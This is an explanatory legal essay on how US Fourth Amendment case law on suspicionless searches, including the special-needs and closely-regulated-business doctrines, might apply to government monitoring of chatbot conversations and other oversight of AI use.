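# Suspicionless search law and the monitoring of AI use

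## What a court asks about monitoring without suspicion

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to search people and their belongings. To carry out a search, an officer usually needs a reason to suspect the particular person and a warrant from a judge. But courts have allowed some searches of people whom nobody suspects of anything. The law on these suspicionless searches developed in cases about physical things, such as urine samples, cars at roadblocks and scrap dealers' yards. Lawmakers who want to oversee the use of artificial intelligence now face the question of whether the US government may have every chatbot conversation checked for signs of a planned attack, which the judges in those cases never had to consider.

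No court has decided whether the Fourth Amendment allows the monitoring of AI use without suspicion. *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress from May 2026, reported that federal courts did not yet seem to have decided even the narrower question of whether users have a constitutional privacy interest in their chatbot histories. Judges do ask their questions in a fixed order, starting with whether the government is doing the monitoring, then whether the monitoring is a "search", and then, if it is, whether the government has a warrant or fits an exception to the warrant requirement. If a company is acting on its own, or if nothing that happened was a search, the challenge fails before the court considers whether the monitoring was reasonable.

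### Who is doing the checking

The Fourth Amendment binds only federal and state government. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone-location records that Google kept, the Supreme Court repeated an old description of the Amendment's purpose, which is to protect people against "arbitrary invasions by governmental officials". An AI company that decides for itself to read its users' conversations may be breaking a privacy statute or a promise to its customers, but it is not violating the Fourth Amendment, even if it then calls the police.

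A government can order a company to search its users' data, pay it to, or pressure it until it does. At some point the company's search becomes "state action", meaning conduct that counts as the government's own. Courts have had to decide where that point lies for companies that scan email for images of child abuse. A law requiring every AI company to check every chatbot conversation would be an easier case than most of those. The companies would have no choice, so a court would very probably treat the checking as the government's.

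### What counts as a search

Courts use two tests, and meeting either one is enough.

The older test is about property. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), agents had attached a GPS tracker to the underside of a Jeep driven by Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner whom they suspected of drug trafficking. They had a warrant, but they installed the tracker a day after the deadline and in Maryland, although the warrant covered only the District of Columbia. For 28 days the tracker reported the Jeep's position to within 50 to 100 feet, producing more than 2,000 pages of data. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because the government had physically occupied private property to obtain information. Under this test, neither physical contact with property nor gathering information is a search on its own.

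A property test alone does not protect against surveillance from a distance. In 1928 the Court held that tapping telephone wires in the public street was not a search because nobody had entered a house. It abandoned that position in *Katz v. United States* (1967), where agents had put an eavesdropping device on a public phone booth, and wrote that the Amendment "protects people, not places". Justice Harlan's concurring opinion supplied the test that judges still use: a search happens when the government invades an expectation of privacy that the person actually holds and that society accepts as reasonable. The test does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public. In *Jones*, the Court stressed that *Katz* had added this test to the property test without replacing it.

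Justice Neil Gorsuch, one of the critics of *Katz* on the Court, complained in a separate opinion in *Chatrie* that nobody knows whether the test depends on the privacy people do expect or the privacy they ought to expect. He has a point, and this uncertainty is a large part of why forecasts about AI monitoring are shaky.

The case law gives little support to the argument that mass scanning barely intrudes because software looks at each conversation for an instant and finds nothing in nearly all of them. The police in *Katz* recorded only 18 minutes of talk, and the Court still held that they had conducted a search. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), where agents aimed a thermal imager at a house, the Court refused to make protection depend on "the quality or quantity of information" the government gets. An officer also can't defend a search by what it turned up, since he couldn't have known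 that beforehand. The drug-dog cases support the argument better, since judges have treated a sniff as no search because it reveals only whether one unlawful thing is present. But a program that looks for signs of a planned attack has to process everything else the user wrote, and it will sometimes flag novelists, so the comparison seems strained.

### Information in a company's hands

A user of an online chatbot sends every word to the company that runs it. Under an older line of cases, that fact would nearly settle the Fourth Amendment question in the government's favour. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cancelled cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. The Court applied the same reasoning in *Smith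 v. Maryland* (1979), where police without a warrant had used a pen register to record the numbers dialled from a robbery suspect's home phone. It held that this was not a search. The two cases established the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection in information they voluntarily give to someone else.

Applied without exceptions, the doctrine would leave most of what people do online open to the police. The Court limited it in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Without a warrant, police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies had ordered phone companies to hand over records of which cell towers a known suspect's phone had connected to. The records averaged 101 location points a day, each placing him within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, for two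 separate reasons. The records were far more revealing than a list of dialled numbers, since people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices. The suspect also had not really "shared" them, because a phone produces them simply by working and modern life is hard to manage without one.

The majority in *Carpenter* was troubled that the tracking power "runs against everyone", not just people under investigation, because companies keep records on all their customers and the police can look back through them. A few years later, a federal appeals court relied on *Carpenter* to strike down a Baltimore programme that had filmed a huge area of the city from the air for twelve hours a day. The Congressional Research Service also notes that federal courts have generally rejected challenges to cameras that read licence plates, typically because a plate is in plain view. Whether mass collection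 counts as a search depends largely on how full a picture it gives of each person, and several judges have warned that using plate readers could become a search if enough of them were linked together or combined with AI.

How far *Carpenter* reaches is still in dispute. The Court called its holding narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* standing, but in *Chatrie* it extended the protection to two hours of location data. NC Criminal Law, in *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a commentary from the University of North Carolina, concluded that the ruling "casts serious doubt" on the third-party doctrine for digital information. This line of cases has drawn objections from opposite directions. TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, points out that telephones and banks were also indispensable to daily life in the 1970s, so indispensability can't explain why the customers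 in *Smith* and *Miller* lost. That seems right, and it suggests putting more weight on how much the records reveal. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), argued instead that an order to produce documents is not a search, because the company looks through its own files and no officer enters anywhere. He added that the founding generation knew such orders well and left no sign of thinking the Fourth Amendment covered them. If producing records required the same justification as a house search, he warned, grand juries and regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission would struggle to do their work. The majority rejected his argument for location records, but it remains the obvious starting point for a government defending a law that requires AI companies to file reports.

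*Katz* protected what a caller said on the telephone, but *Smith* did not protect the number he dialled. Lawyers constantly use the resulting distinction between content, which is the substance of a message, and records about the message, such as who sent it, when, and from which account. For a chatbot, the prompt and the answer are content, while the account name, login times and payment details are records. Congress wrote a similar distinction into the Stored Communications Act of 1986, under which investigators may need anything from a subpoena to a warrant to get data from a provider, depending on the data they want. The Senate committee behind the Act worried that data on a third party's computer might have no constitutional protection. *Carpenter* blurred the distinction by protecting cell-tower data, which are records. The case for protection is still stronger for content, and in *Chatrie*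 the Court described emails and documents on Google's servers as things a user reasonably regards as his own.

### Why no warrant could cover everybody

Suppose a court decides that checking every conversation is a search and that the government is legally responsible for it. The Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches, but when officials are looking for evidence of a crime, they generally need a warrant for the search to be reasonable. To get one, an officer must show a neutral magistrate probable cause, which the Supreme Court describes as a "fair probability" that the place to be searched holds contraband or evidence of a crime. The warrant must also specify the place and the things officers are looking for, so that the search stays within the reasons that justified it.

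Checking all conversations fails both requirements by a wide margin. If one conversation in a million concerned a real attack (an invented figure that may be too high), the chance of finding evidence in any given conversation would be one in a million, which is not a fair probability. And "every conversation" does not describe a place specifically enough to tell an officer where to stop.

A programme that searches everybody resembles the abuse that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent, and judges do notice. In the colonial period British officers carried general warrants and writs of assistance, which let them rummage through homes for evidence without naming a suspect or a particular thing to find. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that a warrant requiring a company to identify phones that had been near a crime scene was a general warrant and therefore invalid.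 Alito reads the history more narrowly, arguing that people hated general warrants because officers ransacked their houses and went through their private papers, not because the government acquired evidence. On that view, software that quietly flags a few messages is much less objectionable than an officer searching a house. The majorities in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* took the broader view that the Amendment should also obstruct "a too permeating police surveillance", a phrase from a 1948 case, and their view is the law for now.

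So a programme of this kind needs an exception. Consent is one, but it mostly works person by person. In one vandalism case, according to the police, the suspect gave them his passcode and permission to search his phone, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. Another exception covers emergencies. In *Carpenter*, the Court left room for warrantless access to records when the need is urgent enough. That would help an agent who has just learned of a bomb and wants one person's messages, but it would do little to justify a programme that runs every day whether or not anything is happening. Two exceptions are more promising for suspicionless monitoring: the special-needs doctrine, which covers searches for a purpose beyond ordinary crime control, and the rules for administrative inspections of regulated businesses. A government defending a chatbot-scanning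 law would say that it wants to prevent attacks and that prosecutions are a side effect. Whether a court believes that depends heavily on who gets the results.

### Four ways of watching AI

Four kinds of oversight raise these questions, and they differ in who checks, what they check and who receives the results. With prompt logging, the AI company records what users type and what the system answers. Its software or staff may search the log for signs of danger, and the results stay with the company until the police ask, unless a law requires the company to report them. With client-side scanning, a program on the user's own phone or computer examines a file or message before the device encrypts or sends it, often by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with a list of known illegal files. A match may go to the company that supplied the program, or on to the authorities. A compute know-your-customer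 rule requires firms that rent out the computing power needed to train and run large AI systems to verify who their customers are, much as banks do. The firms either keep the details or report them to a government agency, and they need not look at what the customer is computing. Watermark checking means running a detector over a text, picture or video to see whether it carries a hidden mark from an AI system. A platform might do this to label the content for its readers, and an agency might do it to trace the content's source, in which case the result goes directly to the government.

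The older cases apply differently to each kind of monitoring. Prompt logs are full of content, so the government would have to rely on the third-party doctrine where *Carpenter* has weakened it most. Scanning on the device raises the property test as well as the privacy test, because a government-required program that goes through the files on somebody's phone closely resembles the tracker under the Jeep. A computing firm's customer details look like the bank records in *Miller*, so the government has a fair chance of showing that it did not conduct a search. For watermarks, the answer depends almost entirely on what the detector is used to check. Checking a picture that somebody has posted publicly is probably not a search, because he knowingly exposed it, but running the same detector over private messages would leave the government with the same difficulty it has with prompt logs.

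## Drug tests and roadblocks: the special-needs cases

The special-needs doctrine is an exception for searches with a purpose beyond ordinary crime control. The Supreme Court developed it mostly between 1985 and 2004, in disputes about urine samples and roadblocks. The name comes from a justice who thought his colleagues were making searches too easy to justify.

### Where the phrase came from

In 1980 a teacher at a New Jersey high school caught two girls smoking in a lavatory. One of them, a 14-year-old known in court papers as T.L.O., said she did not smoke at all. The assistant vice-principal opened her purse and found cigarettes and rolling papers. He kept looking and found marijuana, a list of students who owed her money, and two letters that implicated her in dealing. He gave the evidence to the police.

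In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a school official's search of a student. The majority held that the Fourth Amendment applies to school officials, but that they need only reasonable grounds to suspect that a search will turn up evidence that the student broke the law or a school rule. It set that standard by weighing the school's need to search against the student's privacy. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but thought the majority should not have gone straight to weighing those interests. He argued that the framers had already done so when they required a warrant and probable cause, and that a judge may do it again only where "special needs, beyond the normal need for law enforcement" make those requirements impracticable. He thought schools met that condition because teachers often have to act at once and have no training in judging probable cause.

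Blackmun meant the phrase "special needs" as a limit, since a judge who finds no special need cannot go on to balance the competing interests. The Court later used his wording to approve programmes that tested people whom nobody suspected, although in *T.L.O.* the vice-principal had a teacher's report about a particular girl.

### Train crews and customs officers

The Federal Railroad Administration had evidence that alcohol and drugs had contributed to a number of serious train accidents, so it wrote rules for testing crews. LibreTexts' *The Warrant Requirement*, an open textbook chapter, includes an edited version of the Court's opinion, which describes the rules. Railways had to take blood and urine from the workers directly involved after any train accident that killed someone, did at least $500,000 of damage to railway property, or released hazardous material and led to an injury or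 an evacuation. They could also test workers who broke certain safety rules, such as by ignoring a signal.

In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court held that the tests were government searches, although private railways carried them out, and that they were reasonable. It found a special need because the agency required the tests to prevent accidents, not to help prosecute employees. The Court thought a warrant would add very little, since the rules already fixed who had to give a sample and when, leaving a magistrate almost nothing to decide. Alcohol would also leave the worker's blood while the railway waited for a warrant. The Court thought that requiring suspicion would defeat the purpose of the tests, because a crash scene is chaotic and an impaired worker may show no outward sign before the disaster.

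On the other side of the balance, the Court thought the intrusion was limited. The workers had chosen an industry closely regulated for safety. They gave their samples in a medical setting with nobody watching, and the tests could reveal only alcohol or drug use. In a footnote, the Court left open whether routine use of the results in criminal prosecutions would suggest that the safety purpose was a pretext.

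The Court decided *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* (1989) on the same day. The Customs Service, whose main enforcement job was to stop drug smuggling, required a urine test from employees who wanted to move into posts that involved intercepting drugs, carrying a gun or handling classified material. About 5 of the 3,600 employees it tested came up positive. The Court still upheld the tests for the drug-interdiction and firearms posts. It reasoned that the country needs front-line officers who are fit and can't be bribed or blackmailed, and that a test can work by deterring drug users from applying, even if it catches hardly anyone. The Service could not pass a result to prosecutors without the employee's written consent.

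Education Week (1989) reported that the Court decided the railway case 7 to 2 and the customs case 5 to 4, and sent the question of testing staff who handle classified papers back to the lower court. Justice Antonin Scalia accepted the railway tests because there was a record of accidents, but he dissented in the customs case, *Von Raab*, because he found no record of a drug problem among customs officers.

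### Two roadblocks

Together, the cases give a two-step test. A court first identifies the programmatic purpose, meaning the main aim of the programme as a whole rather than the motive of one officer. If that aim is ordinary crime control, the special-needs doctrine doesn't apply, and a suspicionless programme will nearly always fail. If the aim is something else, the court weighs how serious and real the need is, how intrusive the search is, and how well the programme works.

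Two roadblock cases show how much a checkpoint's legality depends on its purpose. In May 1986, Michigan police set up a checkpoint in Saginaw County shortly after midnight and stopped every passing car to look for drunk drivers. In 75 minutes they stopped 126 cars for about 25 seconds each and made two arrests, a hit rate of 1.6%. One of those arrested had driven straight through without stopping. In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), the Court upheld the checkpoint. It reasoned that drunk driving was a grave danger, that a 25-second stop by uniformed officers who stopped everyone was a slight intrusion, and that the hit rate was high enough.

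The Michigan courts had found, after hearing a lot of testimony, that sobriety checkpoints do not work. The Supreme Court answered that judges should leave the choice between reasonable police methods to officials who answer to voters and know how many officers they have. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, reviewed the evidence that the majority had passed over. Maryland had arrested 143 of the 41,000 motorists who passed through its 125 checkpoints. In one comparison, alcohol-related accidents fell by 10% in a Maryland county with checkpoints and by 11% in a county without them. Fatal accidents doubled in the county with checkpoints and fell from sixteen to three in the other. He called the net effect on road safety "infinitesimal and possibly negative". He seems to have had the stronger argument on the numbers, but a comparison of two counties is thin evidence, and later governments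 have been able to rely on the majority's deference.

Indianapolis police ran roadblocks in 1998 to find illegal drugs. They stopped 1,161 cars and made 104 arrests, a hit rate of about 9%, more than five times the rate in Michigan. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) the Court struck the programme down. The city did not dispute that it was mainly looking for drugs, and the Court had never approved a roadblock whose main aim was to find evidence of ordinary crime. The Court held that the severity of the drug problem was not enough to justify the stops.

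Drunk driving is also a crime, and the Michigan police were also there to arrest people, but the Court distinguished the cases by how closely the stop connects to the danger. Stopping a drunk driver immediately removes a hazard from the road, whereas a car with cocaine in the boot is no more dangerous to other motorists than any other car. If police could describe drug enforcement as public safety, they could describe nearly all policing that way and put up a roadblock for any of it. The Court still thought the Constitution would almost certainly allow a well-tailored roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack.

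### The hospital that called the police

A programme can also fail because of who receives its results. A public hospital in Charleston, South Carolina, tested the urine of certain pregnant patients for cocaine under a policy it worked out with the police and the local prosecutor. According to a case summary from Oxford University Press, the hospital referred women who tested positive to a substance abuse clinic, and those who did not accept treatment faced arrest. Crystal Ferguson and nine other women sued.

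The city made a sympathetic argument that it wanted to get pregnant women off cocaine and protect their babies, and that it used the threat of arrest only to make them accept treatment. A federal appeals court accepted this as a special need. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. It held that the tests, and the reporting of positive results to the police, were unreasonable unless the patients had consented, and it sent the case back to determine whether they had.

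The majority did not doubt that the city's ultimate goal was treatment, but it focused on the tests' immediate objective, which was to produce evidence that the police would use to pressure the patients. Nearly every criminal law has some benevolent ultimate goal, so if judges looked only at that, almost no search programme would count as ordinary law enforcement. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed only with the result, doubted the distinction between ultimate and immediate goals. He objected to the programme because police and prosecutors had been part of it from the start, whereas the earlier special-needs cases had assumed that nobody would use the results for law enforcement.

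### When the need is not real

A search program can pass the purpose step and still be struck down. Georgia required candidates for certain state offices to pass a drug test within 30 days before they qualified for the ballot. The state was not trying to prosecute them, but in *Chandler v. Miller* (1997) the Court struck the law down by 8 votes to 1 because Georgia had no evidence that its politicians used drugs. The test was also poorly designed to catch any who did, since candidates could choose the date and stay clean for it. The Court thought the law was mostly a symbolic gesture against drugs, which does not justify a search.

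*Chandler* is hard to reconcile with *Von Raab*, where there was almost as little evidence of a drug problem. The Court explained that customs officers work among smugglers and drugs every day and their employer can't easily watch them, whereas voters and journalists watch candidates constantly. That distinction is reasonable, but it also means that a government can sometimes justify suspicionless searches without proof of past harm, if the job or place is dangerous enough that one failure would do serious harm.

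Lower courts have enforced the special-need requirement against agencies with a weak case. The D.C. Circuit (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected random drug tests for everyone working at the Forest Service's Job Corps centres, which train young people, because the government had not shown a special need that made individual suspicion impractical there. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Governmental Drug Testing Programs*, courts have mostly accepted special needs in public employment in narrow cases of public safety, law enforcement or national security, and have usually refused when an agency's reason was the general integrity or efficiency of its workplace.

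### Schools, witnesses and subway bags

The Court was more willing to allow drug testing in schools. A school district in Vernonia, Oregon, believed that drug use was rising and that athletes were leading it, so it began testing every student athlete at the start of the season and a random tenth of them each week. James Acton, a seventh grader, wanted to play football, but his parents refused to sign the consent form. In *Vernonia School District 47J v. Acton* (1995), the Court upheld the tests 6 to 3. It stressed that schools have custody of children, that athletes already undress together and choose to join a team, and that a player on drugs can get hurt. The results went only to a few staff and never to the police. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued in dissent that a school is about the easiest place to act on individual suspicion, because teachers watch the same children all day.

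A roadblock set up to investigate a crime can also be constitutional if the police are not investigating the people they stop. In Lombard, Illinois, a driver had killed a 70-year-old cyclist and fled. About a week later, at the same place and around the same time of night, police stopped each car for 10 to 15 seconds, asked whether the occupants had seen anything and handed them a flyer. Robert Lidster swerved towards an officer as he approached, and turned out to be drunk. The Court upheld the checkpoint in *Illinois v. Lidster* (2004) because the officers were asking the public for help with a crime that somebody else had probably committed. That reasoning would not easily apply to software that reads people's messages to judge whether the writer is dangerous.

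A government defending AI monitoring would most like to rely on *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York. After suicide bombers attacked the London Underground in July 2005, New York police began searching bags at subway entrances. Officers picked passengers by a fixed count, such as every tenth person. They looked only in containers big enough to hold a bomb, for no longer than it took to rule one out, and were not supposed to read anything they found. Passengers could refuse the search and leave the station.

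The court in *MacWade* held that preventing a terrorist attack on the subway was a special need, and that the city did not have to show a specific threat. The plaintiffs argued that the searches were pointless because a bomber could walk to the next station. The court accepted expert testimony that unpredictable searches make an attack harder to plan, and it declined to examine the numbers closely, much as the Supreme Court had in *Sitz*. It therefore upheld a permanent programme against terrorism, although the Supreme Court's remark about roadblocks in *Edmond* had concerned only an imminent attack. But *MacWade* is one appeals court's decision, and the search it approved was narrow.

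### Is the test circular?

Scholars complained early that the exception would have no natural stopping point. *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (Probst 2001), a law review note on the hospital case, cites Jennifer Buffaloe's 1997 argument that special needs was "poised to swallow" the preference for warrants. One complaint is that the test is circular, because a court calls a need special when it thinks the need justifies dropping the warrant, then drops the warrant because the need is special. Another is that the balancing favours the government, since it weighs a grave public danger against a few seconds of one person's time. Justice William Brennan had made a similar objection in *T.L.O.*, where he wrote that the only definite feature of the majority's reasonableness standard was that it was not probable cause.

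*Well Isn't That Special?*, another law review note, also criticises the doctrine but reads *Ferguson* as a deliberate attempt to restrict it. That reading is the best reply to the critics. After *Edmond* and *Ferguson*, a government can't pass the purpose step just by describing its programme as public safety, because judges look at what the programme immediately does and who uses the results. *Chandler* shows that judges will sometimes reject a need that the government merely asserts.

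The reply answers the circularity objection better than the deference objection. Once a programme gets past the purpose step, the government usually wins, and *Sitz* and *MacWade* show how little proof of effectiveness a court may ask for. Judges still choose how broadly to describe a purpose. They could describe the same programme as "preventing terrorism" or as "catching people who are planning terrorist crimes", and the two descriptions may lead to opposite results under this test.

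### What a programme against AI-assisted attacks would need

The following is a prediction. Suppose Congress required AI companies to check all prompts for signs that a user was trying to build a biological weapon or plan a mass killing, and a court treated this as a government search.

The government would have to show that the main aim was to prevent a particular kind of catastrophe. Its case would be stronger if the programme looked for only two or three very dangerous activities, and much weaker if it also looked for drug dealing and fraud, since it would then begin to resemble the Indianapolis roadblocks. The government would also need evidence that the danger was real. After *Von Raab* and *MacWade* it might not need a past disaster, but a record of actual attempts would protect the programme from being struck down as Georgia's law was. Finally, it would have to explain why investigators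 could not rely on suspicion. *Skinner* is a decent analogy, since a person quietly working on a pathogen may give no more outward sign than an impaired train driver before a crash.

Intrusion would be much harder to defend. The railway tests could reveal only alcohol or drugs, and the New York officers were not supposed to read papers in the bags they opened. A scanner would take in everything, including what people tell a chatbot about their illnesses and marriages. A subway passenger could also turn round and leave, but if the law covered every AI company, a user could avoid scanning only by giving up AI. Even if scanning by software is still a search, some judges would probably weigh the use of software in the government's favour. *Sitz* suggests that courts would not require the programme to be very effective, though the officials running it would still have to deal with many false alarms.

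The weakest point is the handling of flagged messages. The obvious response to a message about a planned attack is to send it to the police, as the Charleston programme did with positive drug tests. Calling the prosecutions a side effect would probably not help, since Charleston made a similar argument, that its goal was treatment, and lost.

If the only response to finding a prompt is to open a criminal investigation of the person who typed it, judges who follow *Ferguson* would probably conclude that the immediate product of the search is evidence. The New York subway searches support a serious counterargument. Police officers did those searches themselves and would certainly have arrested anyone carrying a bomb, yet the court did not treat the programme as ordinary law enforcement. But finding a bomb stops the attack before any arrest, while finding a prompt stops nothing unless somebody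 acts on it.

A programme in which the company responded first by refusing the request or closing the account would be closer to taking a drunk driver off the road, because it would directly remove some of the danger. A rule like the Customs Service's, which kept test results from prosecutors, would also help. Applying that rule in full to someone about to kill people would be awkward, so a law would probably need an exception for imminent threats. The Court's remark about emergencies in *Edmond* might then support reporting that one user to the police.

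## Junkyards, hotel registers and truck logs: inspecting regulated businesses

The railway workers in *Skinner* lost partly because they had chosen to work in an industry that the government regulates closely for safety. The Supreme Court had developed that idea in earlier cases about business owners who objected to inspections of their premises. Those inspections are called administrative searches, and their purpose is to enforce a regulatory scheme, such as a housing or safety code, rather than to investigate a crime. The cases matter here because a government that can't read every user's chatbot conversations may still be able to inspect the companies that run the chatbots.

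### From a San Francisco flat to a Brooklyn junkyard

In the 1960s San Francisco prosecuted a tenant for refusing to let a housing inspector into his home without a warrant. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, but it made that warrant much easier to get. An inspector who visits every building in turn has no reason to suspect bad wiring in a particular flat, so requiring ordinary probable cause would end routine inspections. The Court therefore let judges approve inspections of a whole area on general grounds, such as those Justice Scalia listed when he summarised *Camara* in his dissent in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015): the time since the last inspection, the nature of the building and the condition of the neighbourhood.

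In *See v. Seattle* the same year, the Court extended the warrant rule to commercial buildings. It also addressed demands for a company's records, which an agency can issue without going to a judge. But the owner must have a chance for pre-compliance review, meaning they can ask a neutral decision-maker whether the demand is reasonable before facing a penalty for refusing.

Owners in a few trades get less protection. The Court accepted warrantless inspections of liquor sellers in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970) and of gun dealers in *United States v. Biswell* (1972). It reasoned that anyone who enters a closely regulated industry knows inspectors will come, so they can't expect much privacy from them.

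The government soon tried to extend this exception to nearly all businesses. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) it argued that workplace-safety inspectors needed no warrant for any business, since federal rules on wages and hours already covered practically all of them. The Court refused because an exception that broad would become the rule. It added that most owners would let an inspector in without a warrant. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) the Court called mining "among the most hazardous" industries in the country and upheld warrantless inspections under a law that required federal inspectors to visit mines at least four times a year.

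The leading case is about a junkyard. In November 1982, according to Quimbee's *New York v. Burger*, a summary for law students, police entered Joseph Burger's yard in Brooklyn to inspect it. He had neither the licence nor the inventory book that New York law required. The officers found stolen vehicles and arrested him. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the inspection and set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

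1. The government must have a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to further that scheme, typically because the inspector needs surprise.
3. The statute must apply with enough certainty and regularity to substitute for a warrant. It has to tell owners to expect inspections, and it has to limit the time, place and scope of what inspectors do.

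New York met the first condition easily, since junkyards were the main market for stolen cars and parts.

*Burger* gives governments latitude in two ways. First, New York's rules for vehicle dismantlers were fairly recent, but the Supreme Court treated the business as a new branch of junkyards and second-hand shops, which the state had regulated for many years. Second, the inspectors were police officers and the state prosecuted Burger for what they found, but the majority saw no problem in a state using both regulation and criminal law against car theft. The majority in *Ferguson*, the hospital case, would probably not have accepted this so readily. New York's highest court later rejected the exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992).

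### The hotel register

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name and address, the size of the party, the car's make and license plate, the dates of the stay, the room, the price and the method of payment. Guests who paid cash, had no reservation or stayed less than 12 hours also had to show photo identification. Hotels had to keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused could be jailed for up to six months.

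In 2003 a group of motel owners brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as written instead of one use of it. The city argued that such a challenge could never succeed, because some inspections would always be legal, for instance in an emergency or with a warrant. In *Patel* the Court answered that those inspections are irrelevant to whether the ordinance is valid, because an officer doesn't need the ordinance to carry them out.

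The Court then struck the inspection rule down, 5 to 4, because it gave hoteliers no pre-compliance review. Police could immediately arrest an owner who refused. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the majority that even if officers had searched a hotel ten times a day for three months and found nothing, the owner could refuse the next demand only "at his or her own peril". The Court assumed, without deciding, that the inspections served a regulatory rather than criminal purpose, so a city can lose even when a court accepts its stated purpose.

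The fix requires little of the police. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without probable cause. A hotelier who objects can ask a neutral decision-maker, such as an administrative law judge, to cancel it. If the officer reasonably suspects that the owner will tamper with the register in the meantime, the officer can guard it until the hearing. The majority did not think this requirement was unusual, because the Justice Department had counted about 335 powers of this kind in federal agencies in 2002. The motel owners had not challenged the duty to keep the register, and the Court left that duty in place.

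Los Angeles also argued that hotels were closely regulated, which would have let it avoid pre-compliance review. The majority said that in 45 years the Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards. Unlike those, hotels were not "intrinsically dangerous", although criminals could use them. Rules about licences, taxes and clean sheets did not amount to a comprehensive scheme of regulation. Even if hotels had qualified, the ordinance would have failed two of the *Burger* conditions. Police could have used subpoenas and warrants obtained without warning the owner, so they did not need warrantless searches, and the ordinance did not limit which hotels they searched or how often.

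Scalia's dissent, which Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas joined, criticized the majority's list of four industries. The Court had turned down only one industry in the same period, he wrote, so the number mostly reflected which cases it chose to hear. Lower courts had added pharmacies, nursing homes, barbershops and rabbit dealers, few of which are very dangerous. He thought the test was what people expect when they enter a trade, and he pointed to at least 41 states where cities had similar register laws. He called it "equal parts 1984 and Alice in Wonderland" for police to guard a register to protect the owner's privacy.

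Scalia seems right about the list but is less convincing about the ordinance, since the subpoena he objected to would usually be very little trouble for the police. Justice Alito dissented separately, arguing that a court shouldn't strike down a whole law when it could stop the bad uses one at a time.

Judges still disagree about how *Patel* affected the definition of a closely regulated industry. Rory Little wrote on the day of the ruling, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, that the Court had apparently narrowed the exception for such industries. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits have since held that danger is one factor among several, while the Eighth Circuit has seemed to treat it as a requirement.

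### Host lists, truck logs and boats

The cases above involved on-site inspections. Four later rulings applied the same doctrine to a steady flow of data to the government.

New York City wanted to stop landlords from turning homes into illegal hotels, so it passed a law requiring home-sharing platforms to hand over data about their hosts every month. *Federal Court* (2019), a note from the privacy group EPIC, lists the required data as names, contact details, financial data and rental histories, even for hosts nobody suspected of anything. In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* (2019), Judge Paul Engelmayer temporarily blocked the law because it probably violated the Fourth Amendment. One problem, Fortune (2019) reported, was that the platforms had no neutral forum in which to object before each monthly deadline. Engelmayer also objected that the law covered every short-term listing in the city,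 and SDNY Blog quotes him contrasting it with "a tailored subpoena". He wrote that before electronic storage, it would have been "unthinkable" for a city to try to make a whole industry copy its customer records every month. This was one trial judge's preliminary ruling, but it is the closest precedent for a law that would make AI companies regularly send user data to an agency.

Truckers had less success in court. Federal law has limited their driving hours since 1935, and for decades drivers recorded those hours on paper, which made cheating easy. In 2012 Congress ordered regulators to require devices connected to the engine, and told them to consider drivers' privacy and the risk of harassment. The devices record whether the engine is running, the time and the truck's approximate location, according to Justia's 2016 summary of the truckers' case. In that case, *Owner-Operator Independent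 Drivers Association v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the devices under the closely-regulated exception, so it did not need to decide whether using them was a search. The Supreme Court refused to review the decision in June 2017, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2017).

In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023), the Fifth Circuit set aside a federal rule that required charter boat owners to install tracking devices. People often cite the ruling as a Fourth Amendment victory, so it needs careful reading. The boats take six to eight passengers at a time and account for about 0.2% of the fishing in the Gulf of Mexico. Each tracker cost about $3,000 plus a monthly fee and reported the boat's position at least once an hour, even when the owner took the boat out for fun.

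It did so on statutory grounds. The fisheries statute did not authorise the tracking requirement. The agency had also broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, by ignoring commenters who said tracking violated their Fourth Amendment rights and failing to weigh costs against benefits. The owners already had to report their trips, and the government's lawyer could not name one inaccurate report.

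The court used the Fourth Amendment as a backup argument. If the statute were ambiguous, Judge Jennifer Elrod wrote, the court would read it narrowly to avoid a serious constitutional problem. To show that the problem was serious, she concluded that charter fishing is not closely regulated. Only one of the other two judges joined that part. Although Elrod wrote near the start that the rule "very likely violated the Fourth Amendment", a footnote makes clear that the court did not decide the question. The court did hold, unanimously, that an agency has to answer a privacy objection when the public raises one. An agency writing rules for AI companies could lose on that ground without any judge deciding the constitutional question.

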